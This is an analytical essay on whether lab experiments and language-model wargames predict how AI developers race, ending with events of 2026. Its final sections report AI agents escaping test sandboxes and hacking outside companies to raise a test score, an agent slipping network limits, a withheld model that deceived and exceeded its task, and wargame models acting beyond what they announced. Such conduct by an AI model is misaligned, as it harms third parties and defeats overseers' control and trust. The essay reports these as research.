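Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, gave construction executives a more familiar task. The executives, who averaged more than 20 years in the industry, bid for the right to supply an item whose cost nobody knew. The lowest bidder won and earned the bid minus the true cost. Each bidder had a private estimate of the cost, and in some rounds that estimate could be up to $12 too high or too low.

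The lowest bidder in such an auction usually has the lowest estimate, which is probably too low. With four bidders, if the lowest estimate is $100, the item will cost about $107.20 on average. A bid of $105 seems to leave a profit of $5, but a bidder who wins with it will lose $2.20 on average, an effect economists call the winner's curse.

The winning bid was too low to make money on average in 67 percent of the executives' auctions and 66 percent of the students'. The executives lost an average of $1.01 per auction and the students 37 cents, although both would have made about $5 in equilibrium. There were only five executives, so the study can't rule out a moderate difference between the groups, but it does show that long experience doesn't always prevent people from bidding too low.

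*Bidding in Common Value Auctions* (Dyer and Kagel, 1996) looked at the construction industry to explain why such people don't go bankrupt. Contractors learn ways of evaluating a job that keep them from bidding too low, and the industry has mechanisms that help them escape when they do. Their costs also differ, so a low bid may come from a company that can do the job more cheaply.

Dyer and colleagues expect the winner's curse to be strongest in new markets, where nobody has had time to develop such rules of thumb. If several companies estimate what leadership in AI is worth, the one that spends most may be the one that has overestimated it most. Its executives' experience with software or cloud computing would help little if the prize is unlike anything they have competed for before.

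Professionals are sometimes more trusting than students, however. Fréchette describes a study by Fehr and List in which chief executives from Costa Rica's coffee-mill sector played a trust game. One player could send money to another, the experimenter tripled it, and the second player decided how much to return. The chief executives sent more than students did. If executives are also more willing than students to trust rivals, student experiments may make agreements look harder to reach than they are.

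### Political elites

Emilie Hafner-Burton, Alex Hughes and David Victor argued in *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* (2013) that researchers should not assume political leaders make decisions the way students do. In their view, experience makes leaders better at strategic bargaining but can also make them overconfident.

By contrast, Joshua Kertzer's 2022 analysis suggests that experimental results from ordinary people often hold for political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Kertzer collected 162 comparisons in which researchers ran the same experiment on both groups. The researchers randomly varied something, such as a detail of a scenario, and measured how much it changed people's responses. According to Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by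 Joshua Kertzer*, the size of the change differed significantly between the groups in only 19 comparisons, or 12 percent.

Guntermann and Lenz found that most of the experiments behind this reassuring figure hardly affected anyone. Two groups that both ignore a piece of information will look alike, even if they would react differently to something they cared about. After Guntermann and Lenz removed unsuitable comparisons and combined similar ones, only 28 treatments had significantly affected the public. Elites and the public reacted differently to 43 percent of those, and to 63 percent of the 30 treatments that had significantly affected elites.

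These higher figures probably exaggerate the difference. Many of the elite samples were small, so an effect was likely to be significant only if it was large or chance had inflated the estimate. Selecting the significant effects therefore makes elites look more unusual than they are. The evidence doesn't establish whether elites react differently rarely or often.

Kertzer also compared what elites and the public thought about foreign policy. The correlation between their views was between 0.38 and 0.80, depending on the year, and rose to between 0.76 and 0.90 after adjusting for demographic differences. The two groups can still disagree when the correlation is high. If 30, 50 and 70 percent of the public supported three policies, and 50, 70 and 90 percent of elites did, the correlation would be perfect even though support was 20 points higher among elites for every policy.

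Kertzer's results and the argument by Hafner-Burton and colleagues could both be right, because someone may respond to a new fact as a voter would and still be much better than a voter at bargaining with an opponent. Pauly found that senior officials were more cautious than undergraduates in Cold War games. This finding bears more directly on how leaders would behave in an AI race, because the players had to deal with a developing crisis.

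One result suggests that holding office does not remove the temptation to use power against rivals. Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. Committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening were the most willing. These associations do not establish cause, but they fit the fear players described in Intelligence Rising that a rival would become permanently dominant.

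### Decisions by groups

Companies and governments make big decisions in groups, which can be more careful or more aggressive than individuals. In an experiment by Sheremeta and Zhang, four teams of two competed in a Tullock contest, and teammates could exchange messages before choosing a bid. Teams bid 25 percent less than individuals, and their bids varied less. They also made safer choices between simple lotteries, which may explain part of the difference.

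Bruner, Cox and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Strategic Thinking in Contests* that the discussion itself mattered. They had 188 students bid alone and then in pairs. Before bidding together, each student sent their partner a suggested bid and the reasons for it. These suggestions were about as high on average as the students' individual bids, so joining a team did not by itself make people more careful. Students whose messages stressed winning and ignored the cost tended to bid more. A board may therefore restrain a chief executive only if somebody on it talks about costs.

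Other experiments have found that groups have the opposite effect. Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010), in *Intergroup conflict and intra-group punishment in an experimental contest game*, found that groups spent substantially more than individuals. In this kind of contest, each member decides how much of their own money to contribute, rather than agreeing with the others on a single bid, and everyone in the winning group benefits.

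Suppose two groups of four compete, and winning is worth 120 points to each member. In equilibrium, each group spends 30 points in total, the same as a lone player would, because each member would rather let teammates do the spending. Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, reports that groups spend up to five times the equilibrium amount, or 150 points in this example. When members can punish teammates who contribute too little, spending reaches up to nine times the equilibrium amount, or 270 points.

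Spending at those multiples is less irrational than it looks. A win is worth 480 points to the four members together, so two perfectly united groups would each spend 120 points in equilibrium, and 150 is only 25 percent more. Much of the extra spending could therefore come from loyalty to the group, which is good for teammates but makes the contest more expensive for everyone.

An AI company has elements of both designs. A board that approves a budget resembles one of Sheremeta and Zhang's teams, while engineers who own shares and choose how hard to work resemble members of Abbink's groups. A company with a cautious board could still race because its staff are determined to win.

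Leaders also influence how hard a group competes. Sheremeta describes an experiment by Eisenkopf in which group members adjusted their effort to their leader's recommendations. Members put in the most effort when their leader gained from high effort and the least when their leader gained from low effort. This suggests that investors who want a less intense AI race should look at what they pay chief executives for.

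The effect of communication depends on who is talking. Rivals who can talk to each other often spend less, and Sheremeta reports that this is true of groups as well as individuals. But talking within a group helps its members coordinate against the other side. Cason, Sheremeta and Zhang (2015), in *Asymmetric and Endogenous Within-Group Communication in Competitive Coordination Games*, studied contests in which talking within groups made competition fiercer and left people worse off. According to Sheremeta, groups still consistently chose to talk internally.

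### Stakes, time and reputation

A common objection to laboratory experiments is that people would behave more sensibly if more money were at stake. Fréchette describes a 1999 study by Cooper and colleagues that tested this with students and textile-industry managers in China. Some participants played firms that could hide their productivity to keep a central planner from setting them harder targets. Students who played one of the game's equilibria could expect to earn 30 yuan at the lower rate of pay and 150 yuan at the higher rate. At the time, an associate professor earned 1,200 yuan a month.

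Students in the role of firms played more strategically at first when they were paid five times as much, but the difference had disappeared by the end of 36 games. Higher pay seems to have made them learn faster without changing what they learned. This is somewhat reassuring about small laboratory payments, although the gap between any laboratory payment and the cost of a data centre is far more than fivefold.

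Wealth may matter separately from the size of the prize. When Chowdhury and co-authors gave some contestants an extra payment to keep win or lose, without changing the budget they could bid from, those contestants bid less. A large company with a profitable existing business might similarly compete less fiercely than a start-up with no other income, even if both could raise the same amount for AI.

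There is much less evidence about how having more time affects decisions. Cooper and colleagues found that players became more strategic over 36 games, but practising a game for an afternoon is different from spending months on one decision. Nobody appears to have compared a race that people decide in minutes with the same race played over several months. More time could let people calm down, or it could give each side longer to convince itself that the other is cheating.

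The best-known controlled evidence on reputation comes from John List's experiments with sports-card dealers. Buyers offered dealers different prices for cards whose quality was hard to judge. In the laboratory, dealers who received a generous offer tended to supply a better card. When List sent buyers to a real card market, where dealers didn't know they were in an experiment, local dealers, who had more reason to care about repeat business, still did this to some extent, but dealers from out of town hardly did.

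This result concerns honesty towards customers, not competition between rivals. The laboratory races can't show how much a reputation for safety would restrain a company, because their players had no reputation to lose. The card market suggests that reputation restrains sellers most when buyers can eventually discover what they bought. It would do less to protect safety work that only the company can see.

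### Levitt and List against Camerer

List's card dealers became part of a wider dispute about laboratory experiments. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), Steven Levitt and John List argued that people behave differently in a laboratory for several reasons. They know a researcher is watching, so they may try to look kind or fair. The stakes are small, the setting lacks the cues and habits of ordinary life, and volunteers may differ from people who choose a particular job.

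Colin Camerer replied in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2015). He reviewed studies that measured similar behaviour in the laboratory and in the field, and found no replicated case in which a laboratory result failed to carry over when the two settings were closely matched. He also reanalysed List's data and concluded that there was only weak evidence that dealers behaved differently in the two settings.

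Camerer has the stronger argument about laboratory experiments in general, but it applies only when the laboratory setting matches the one outside. Experimenters can recruit card dealers to sell real cards in a laboratory, but they can't recreate a race between companies with thousands of employees to build a technology that does not exist yet. Even if Camerer is entirely right, the studies in that review don't show that results from two strangers clicking Safe or Unsafe would hold for those companies.

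If people behave better when they are watched, laboratory races could understate recklessness in decisions that outsiders can't see. They could also overstate it in decisions that outsiders can see, because investors, journalists and governments watch AI companies much more closely than a researcher watches an anonymous online participant.

### Direction, size and level

Kessler and Vesterlund argued that differences between settings change an effect's size more easily than they reverse its direction. Fréchette describes an experiment by Huck and Müller that can be used to check this. They gave students and a representative sample of Dutch adults a set of gambles known as the Allais paradox, in which many people make choices that contradict the standard theory of rational choice.

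Some participants considered imaginary prizes of millions of euros, and others considered imaginary prizes of up to €25. The larger prizes made contradictory choices more common by 31 percentage points among students and 28 among the wider public, so the effect had the same direction and nearly the same size in both groups. However, the overall rate of contradictory choices was about 15 percentage points higher among the public than among students, regardless of prize size.

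A rate measured in the laboratory, such as "people choose Unsafe 56 percent of the time," is probably the kind of result least likely to hold in a real AI race. Such rates depend on everything about the setting, including differences unrelated to the factor the experimenter is studying.

Competition between groups has also been studied outside the laboratory. Sheremeta describes an experiment by Erev and colleagues in which people picked oranges in a grove. Teams that could win a bonus by outperforming another team picked 35 percent more. The pattern was similar in a laboratory experiment in which people did real work.

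The direction of an effect can differ between students and professionals, though. When Dyer and colleagues increased the number of bidders from four to seven, the executives became slightly more cautious, whereas students in related experiments had become more aggressive. The executives had been losing money before the change and the students had been making it, so the difference may come from their recent results rather than their profession. That would still make it hard to apply the student result to AI, where some companies are profitable and others are making heavy losses.

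Fréchette found similar results in nine of 13 studies, but not in the other four. In one of those four, bank employees moved further from the theoretical prediction as they gained experience with pricing options, while students moved closer. The direction of an effect in the laboratory is a good starting point for predicting what a company will do, but it deserves less confidence when the company's situation gives it a different reason to act.

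### Did drug companies race?

Testing theories of racing on real companies would be better, even though it means relying on history again. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson did this in *Racing to Invest?* (1994), using internal data on research programmes at ten large pharmaceutical companies. If the companies had been racing as simple models predict, each should have responded strongly to its rivals' investments.

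Cockburn and Henderson found little sign that companies were racing. Rivals' investments were only weakly correlated, and differences in the companies' abilities and changes in scientific opportunity better explained how much they spent. Companies that invest in the same field at once are therefore not necessarily racing, since they may all have noticed the same promising science.

But a weak correlation doesn't rule out racing. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, followers who were close behind kept competing while those far behind gave up. If a leader's extra spending prompts one rival to spend $80 million more and another to spend $80 million less, their average response is zero even though both reacted strongly.

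Drug research also differs from AI in ways that discourage a race. Several companies can profit from different drugs for the same disease, so coming second is often worthwhile. Regulators require trials before a drug goes on sale, which limits how much time a company can save by neglecting safety. The study shows that large research companies don't automatically race, but it doesn't show what they would do if they believed one winner would take everything.

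### Which findings are likeliest to hold for AI developers

The laboratory finding most likely to apply to a few large AI companies is that competitors spend more when they believe the prize is bigger. The incentive is simple, and investors who share the belief will provide more money. The finding that close followers keep competing is also likely to hold, because staff and shareholders have their own reasons to keep a company from giving up while it still seems to have a chance.

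Direct talks between rivals will probably reduce competition outside the laboratory too, provided each side can check what the other does. I expect the effect to be smaller because, unlike a laboratory participant, a chief executive who agrees to slow down has to persuade a board, investors and ambitious employees.

It is less clear whether AI companies will spend more than their incentives justify. Careful boardroom discussion should reduce overbidding, while loyalty and rivalry among staff could increase it. A winner's curse is plausible because the prize is new, but laboratory figures can't be used to estimate how large the overspending would be.

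The tendency to respond to a rival's unsafe choice by also choosing unsafely could also hold outside the laboratory, since Baumann and colleagues found that news about competitors changes real firms' investment plans. But a company that competes on safety could respond by choosing more safely, if customers could tell which company was safer.

People facing a 90 percent maximum risk of a setback acted no more safely than those facing 60 percent. This result is the least likely to carry over outside the experiment because large companies, unlike online participants, have lawyers and insurers whose job is to notice when the cost of an accident rises. Governments therefore shouldn't conclude from it that stricter liability would fail to make AI developers more careful.

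## Wargames and races played by language models

Experimental wargames may need more games than researchers can easily run with people. League and Dawson (2026) point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that language models can play hundreds of games in hours. Researchers can also repeat a game with only one sentence changed. Most earlier game-playing software chose from a fixed menu of moves, but *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) shows that language models can play games in which players describe any move they like.

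Some researchers use the models as stand-ins for human leaders. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise in which an AI system played Russia against NATO defence attachés in an imaginary Arctic crisis, to test whether it could credibly imitate a state. Other researchers study the models because leaders may take advice from them or let them act. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes games in which intelligence officers make decisions with AI assistants. For this second purpose, any aggression by the models matters even if no human leader would behave the same way.

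### Early experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five models make decisions for invented countries while a language model described the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful moves were more common than aggressive ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons.

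*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared players simulated by language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Changes in how the researchers presented the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

Models don't always play more aggressively than people, though. In a Taiwan exercise described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI-run American security council signalled that it wanted to avoid confrontation, and the Chinese team, played by Americans, attacked two of Taiwan's outlying island groups. The same team backed down against a human council that seemed readier to fight. Two games could easily differ by chance, but a cautious player can also end up in a war.

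### Simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. In every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They picked from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident.

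The percentages in the table are shares of the 14 times that each model led a country. The wins exclude games that a model played against a copy of itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
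| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Panda and Reddie report a higher figure for tactical nuclear use, 95 percent, presumably because they count a game if either side used the weapons. Counting each side separately, the models used them 32 times out of 42, or 76 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two of GPT-5.2's less extreme choices to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

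GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight cases with a deadline, but in only one of six without one. This fits the worry that a side about to lose an AI race might attack the leader while it still can. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the stakes and the story changed along with the time limit. Playing the same crisis with and without a deadline would show how much the deadline itself matters.

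The models' announcements did not reliably predict their actions. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but once the conflict reached the nuclear level, it usually went further than it had announced. Such behaviour would be a problem for governments that let models carry out an agreement, although the models here were only announcing moves and had not signed any treaty.

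### Where the escalation comes from

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at first could not produce similar escalation. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided even the demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

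Panda and Reddie attribute escalation to training texts, which contain much more about threats and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson suggest that the goals players are given may matter more, but they ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have settled the question. Their players could also describe any move, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, which may explain some of the difference between the studies' results.

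Explicit goals may also partly explain why players raced more in Intelligence Rising than in RAND's exercises. Escalation can still be realistic when players are given an explicit goal. A government that has decided to win an AI race is probably more dangerous than one that hasn't, so researchers need to know which goals real governments have.

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one model, varying both the goals and the kind of moves. If 300 runs were split equally among the four combinations, each comparison would have 150 runs on each side, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in nuclear use from 50 to about 34 percent. Researchers could test an AI race in the same way, by telling half the companies to be first and letting the others choose their own aims.

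### Language models in the AI race experiment

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the race game in which rival companies choose Safe or Unsafe development. Both designers of the original human experiment took part in the study. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54 percent.

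Groups with similar averages can behave differently. The researchers used a program to group players whose first five rounds looked alike, and it found eleven patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 player fell into one of two. The study's design partly explains this, because it compared 340 different people with 60 players from each model, and each model raced against copies of itself. Even so, running one model more often is a poor substitute for recruiting a varied group of people.

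The models also responded differently to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk of a setback was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Using Claude to predict the human experiment would have given the right direction but greatly overestimated the effect, which was small and uncertain in people.

Instructions about personality had an even larger effect. When Pham and colleagues changed a model's assigned attitude to risk from the most cautious of six levels to the most daring, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk, by contrast, had hardly mattered. A researcher who tells a model to play an ambitious chief executive may therefore learn mostly how the model responds to the word "ambitious".

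The study also tested races with three, four and five players, which the human experiment did not. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures can't isolate the effect of more competition.

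In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. The way the researchers counted leaders could produce this difference by itself. They included players tied for first place, and when everyone plays Safe, all of them are tied, so the safest races contain many leaders and nobody in last place. The difference therefore may not show that falling behind makes a player less safe, and GPT-5.4-nano showed hardly any difference.

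Some models may not be able to follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven, understood the race. It was right 97 percent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 percent when updating the state of the race and 17 percent when calculating expected earnings. More capable models may do much better, but Pham and colleagues did not give the seven the same test.

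An earlier study, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play a regulator, an AI developer and a user. The developer had no rival, so the game was about regulation and trust, not racing.

### Contests and auctions

Nobody seems to have tested whether language models overbid as people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 comparisons of models and people in strategic games, none of which used a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction. In the games studied, models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the Nash equilibrium than people. If that also holds in contests, races between models will understate how much people overspend.

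*Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game where players divide a fixed force among several battlefields. People did better than the models. Because the force is fixed, the game tests how well players allocate resources but can't show whether they overbid.

Auctions provide a closer comparison. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports more than 1,000 auctions with five models. When the highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, most models erred in the opposite direction from people. But for three of the models, the order of difficulty across auction types was much the same as for people. The model that reasoned before bidding came close to the equilibrium, so it bid better but no more like a person.

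Models also vary less than people in auctions. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), over 60 rounds, 40 people and 40 simulated players set the lowest price they would accept. Some people chose the limits of 0 and 100, while the models never went above 80. The outcome of an AI race may depend on the most reckless developer, so a method that leaves out extreme players could miss the behaviour that matters most.

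### Objections to using models as players

In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames. They expect models to match and eventually surpass human experts at strategic planning, but also describe several reasons to distrust the games.

An AI adjudicator that can describe any outcome may be biased or inconsistent, or may escalate the scenario itself. It is then hard to tell whether the players or the adjudicator caused a war. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) measures how often AI judges change their rulings on the same moves. It doesn't estimate how often a changed ruling would alter a game's ending, because the players would have responded to the new ruling with different moves. Pham and colleagues avoided the problems of AI adjudication by having ordinary software calculate the results.

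**One model in several roles.** Matlin and colleagues warn that the risks grow when AI systems are both players and adjudicators, because people have less oversight. Suppose the same model plays two governments and the adjudicator, and tends to predict that treaties will fail. One government may cheat, the other may expect it, and the adjudicator may rule that inspectors noticed nothing. All three results would reflect the same tendency in the model, so their agreement would not be independent evidence that treaties fail.

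Developers train language models to be helpful and honest, which can make it hard for the models to play a ruthless adversary convincingly. Models also tend to agree with their users, so they may confirm what an exercise's organisers already believe. A model's stated reasons may also not be what produced its choice. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, but a model's statement that it attacked because it feared defeat is weak evidence of why it attacked.

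A language model playing a wargame may repeat what people have written. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. The training texts of recent models probably include many predictions that AI companies will race and neglect safety. If a model playing an AI company acts recklessly, it may just be repeating those predictions, in which case its behaviour can't confirm them.

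One result from Pham and colleagues doesn't fit this worry. Qwen never chose Unsafe when they told the race as a story about technology, but it did so up to about 33 percent of the time in other stories with the same rules. However, Qwen often failed to keep track of the race, so this result is weak evidence about stronger models. Researchers could train two small models that differ only in whether their training texts include writing about AI races, and compare how they play.

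### What controlled variation can show

The best reply to these objections is that researchers can change one thing at a time and see how a model responds. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in a conflict with a non-nuclear one. The researchers wrote the first nine rounds and let each model choose only the last move, so the language of the prompt was the only difference. The models recommended fewer strikes when the prompt was in Japanese. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter found that two simple interventions greatly reduced escalation in an earlier study's wargame.

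These results are good evidence about models, and they matter to anyone who plans to use one as an adviser. They apply most directly to the versions tested. More runs cannot remove a bias that all the runs share, a problem League and Dawson compare to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

Comparing a model's behavior in two conditions can remove bias that affects both equally. Suppose a model playing an AI company skips safety work in 70 percent of games when it is behind and 40 percent when it is level with its rivals. If its training adds 20 points to both figures, the 30-point difference is still correct. But if the training texts often describe trailing companies that cut corners, the training may have produced the difference. Varying the company's position would then show accurately what the model responds to but reveal nothing new about companies.

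### Whether the results apply to people

Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to treat games between models as evidence about human judgement. League and Dawson agree that such games are much better evidence about models than about how people would fight a war, though they still want to call them wargames. The race and auction studies support this view. Models sometimes respond in the same direction as people, but nobody can yet predict which responses will match, and the rates differ widely between models.

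Models can still help researchers prepare experiments with people. Before recruiting players, researchers could run a few hundred automated games, which could reveal that a treaty game has a loophole or that one version of the inspections makes cheating pointless. A model may also find a move that the designers overlooked, and former officials could then judge whether a real government might try it. If they thought one might, their judgement, rather than the model's play, would provide some support for a possibility claim.

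Models' behaviour will also matter more for predicting human decisions if leaders rely on models' advice. Researchers could measure the influence of this advice by giving an AI adviser to half the human teams in a simulated AI race, then comparing how much safety work the two groups do and how often they break agreements.

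## How the exercises compare with what developers and governments did in 2025 and 2026

The Intelligence Rising study covers games up to July 2024, so what companies and governments have done since then is a first check on the patterns its facilitators recorded. The check is rough because nobody wrote the patterns as forecasts with deadlines, and "slow and reactive governments" is vague enough to fit many events. The table therefore gives, for each pattern, evidence that would have changed the verdict.

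| Pattern in the exercises | Verdict in early December 2026 | What would have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| No delay for safety | False as a general rule, untested for a system that could decide the race | OpenAI releasing GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule despite its test results |
| Public safety talk, private neglect | Partly matched | OpenAI monitoring all its tool-using models before the July break-ins |
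| Slow and reactive governments | Mostly matched | Rules on testing inside companies that took effect before any agent escaped |
| National blocs | Mixed | Washington and American companies agreeing about weapons and the pace of development |
| Theft of model secrets | Partly matched | An independent inquiry finding little copying of American models |
| Broken agreements | No test yet | A slowdown agreement with inspections that the parties keep, or break |
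| Attacks by the side behind | No test yet | A state sabotaging a leader that is close to a decisive system, or choosing not to |

### Two pauses and a cancelled release

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment. The agents had hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

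On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

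This first pause began in July and delayed the new models only briefly. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that releasing it would require stronger safeguards. GPT-6 Astra went on sale that month.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarises the company's November publication *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.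 Customers could still use ChatGPT during the pause.

Neither pause contradicts what happened in Intelligence Rising. The teams that refused to delay already had radically transformative AI, whereas OpenAI interrupted the training of models still in development. Some teams also paused at that earlier stage.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a closer comparison, because the company held back a model that was almost ready on safety grounds, despite having strong rivals. It had planned to release the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back.

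The stakes were much lower than in the last turn of a game, though. OpenAI gave up an improvement on a model it had launched only weeks earlier, not its chance to win the race. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so a company that cared only about its customers might have made the same choice. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by mid-November.

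These events refute the claim that developers never stop for safety, but they don't show what a company would do with a system it expected to decide the race. The evidence would be stronger if a developer withheld its best model for many months while a rival sold an equally good one.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the cancellation but objects that a private company should not be the one to decide. The objection also matters for forecasting, because a company that makes such a decision alone can reverse it when it has more to lose.

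### What prompted the pauses

Rivals' behaviour does not seem to have triggered either pause. OpenAI disclosed its slowdown in August even though Anthropic had argued a few days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Anthropic later moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and froze some of its training environments, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper. The company had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had escaped from a test environment.

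In both companies, the immediate cause was an accident that did limited damage. The exercises and experiments hardly allow for such accidents, because the setback in Fernández Domingos and Han's race and the safety roll in Intelligence Rising both come at the end, when it is too late to play more safely. Real developers had a warning and time to respond, which may be one reason they looked more cautious than the players.

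This is encouraging only if dangerous systems cause small accidents before they cause a catastrophe. A company that slows down after small accidents could still be unprepared for a system whose first serious failure is a catastrophe.

### Racing in spending and releases

The race continued despite these interruptions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that OpenAI was releasing models at "breakneck speed". GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed later that month. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list on the stock market, which gives each a reason to impress investors.

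Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026, reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, total as much as $740 billion, an increase of 80 percent. This increase matches the laboratory finding that competitors spend more when they think the prize is bigger. It doesn't show that the companies are overbidding, because nobody knows what the prize is worth.

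A fall in spending after the July break-ins would have been good evidence against a race. Shorter safety tests after a rival's release would have been good evidence that competition makes companies less careful, which is the more worrying claim, but there is little public information about how long companies test their models, or why.

### Safety talk and private neglect

In Intelligence Rising, company players told governments how much safety mattered while putting most of their talent into faster progress. OpenAI's account of its own practices partly matches this behavior. Before the July incident, the company focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

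OpenAI had also promised in its *Preparedness Framework* to apply safeguards during development to any model that reached a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not it planned to release the model. On 7 August, 17 days after disclosing the break-ins, the company judged that Astra might be at that level. It then extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, as the promise required, but such a promise only helps once the company has recognised how capable its model is.

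California sued OpenAI on 18 November because, according to the state's attorney general, agents had escaped from testing environments in at least 80 incidents.

A safety failure doesn't prove that a company neglected safety, since a company can work hard on containment and still get it wrong. In the games, facilitators could see how much talent each team assigned to safety. To judge real companies the same way, outsiders would need to know what share of staff and computing power goes to safety work, and whether that share falls when a rival pulls ahead.

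Some outsiders now have better access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. This access could matter because Transluce had already reported an incident that OpenAI had not confirmed, in which agents apparently from OpenAI tried to hack a Department of Education website (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). If the assessors find that the company's private records are much worse than its public statements, the evidence for the pattern seen in the games will look stronger.

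OpenAI has also openly supported both limiting AI and continuing to advance it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### Governments

Before the July incident, governments had already adopted rules for AI developers, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI has published a framework explaining how it meets the requirements of both. In most games, by contrast, facilitators saw reactive policy.

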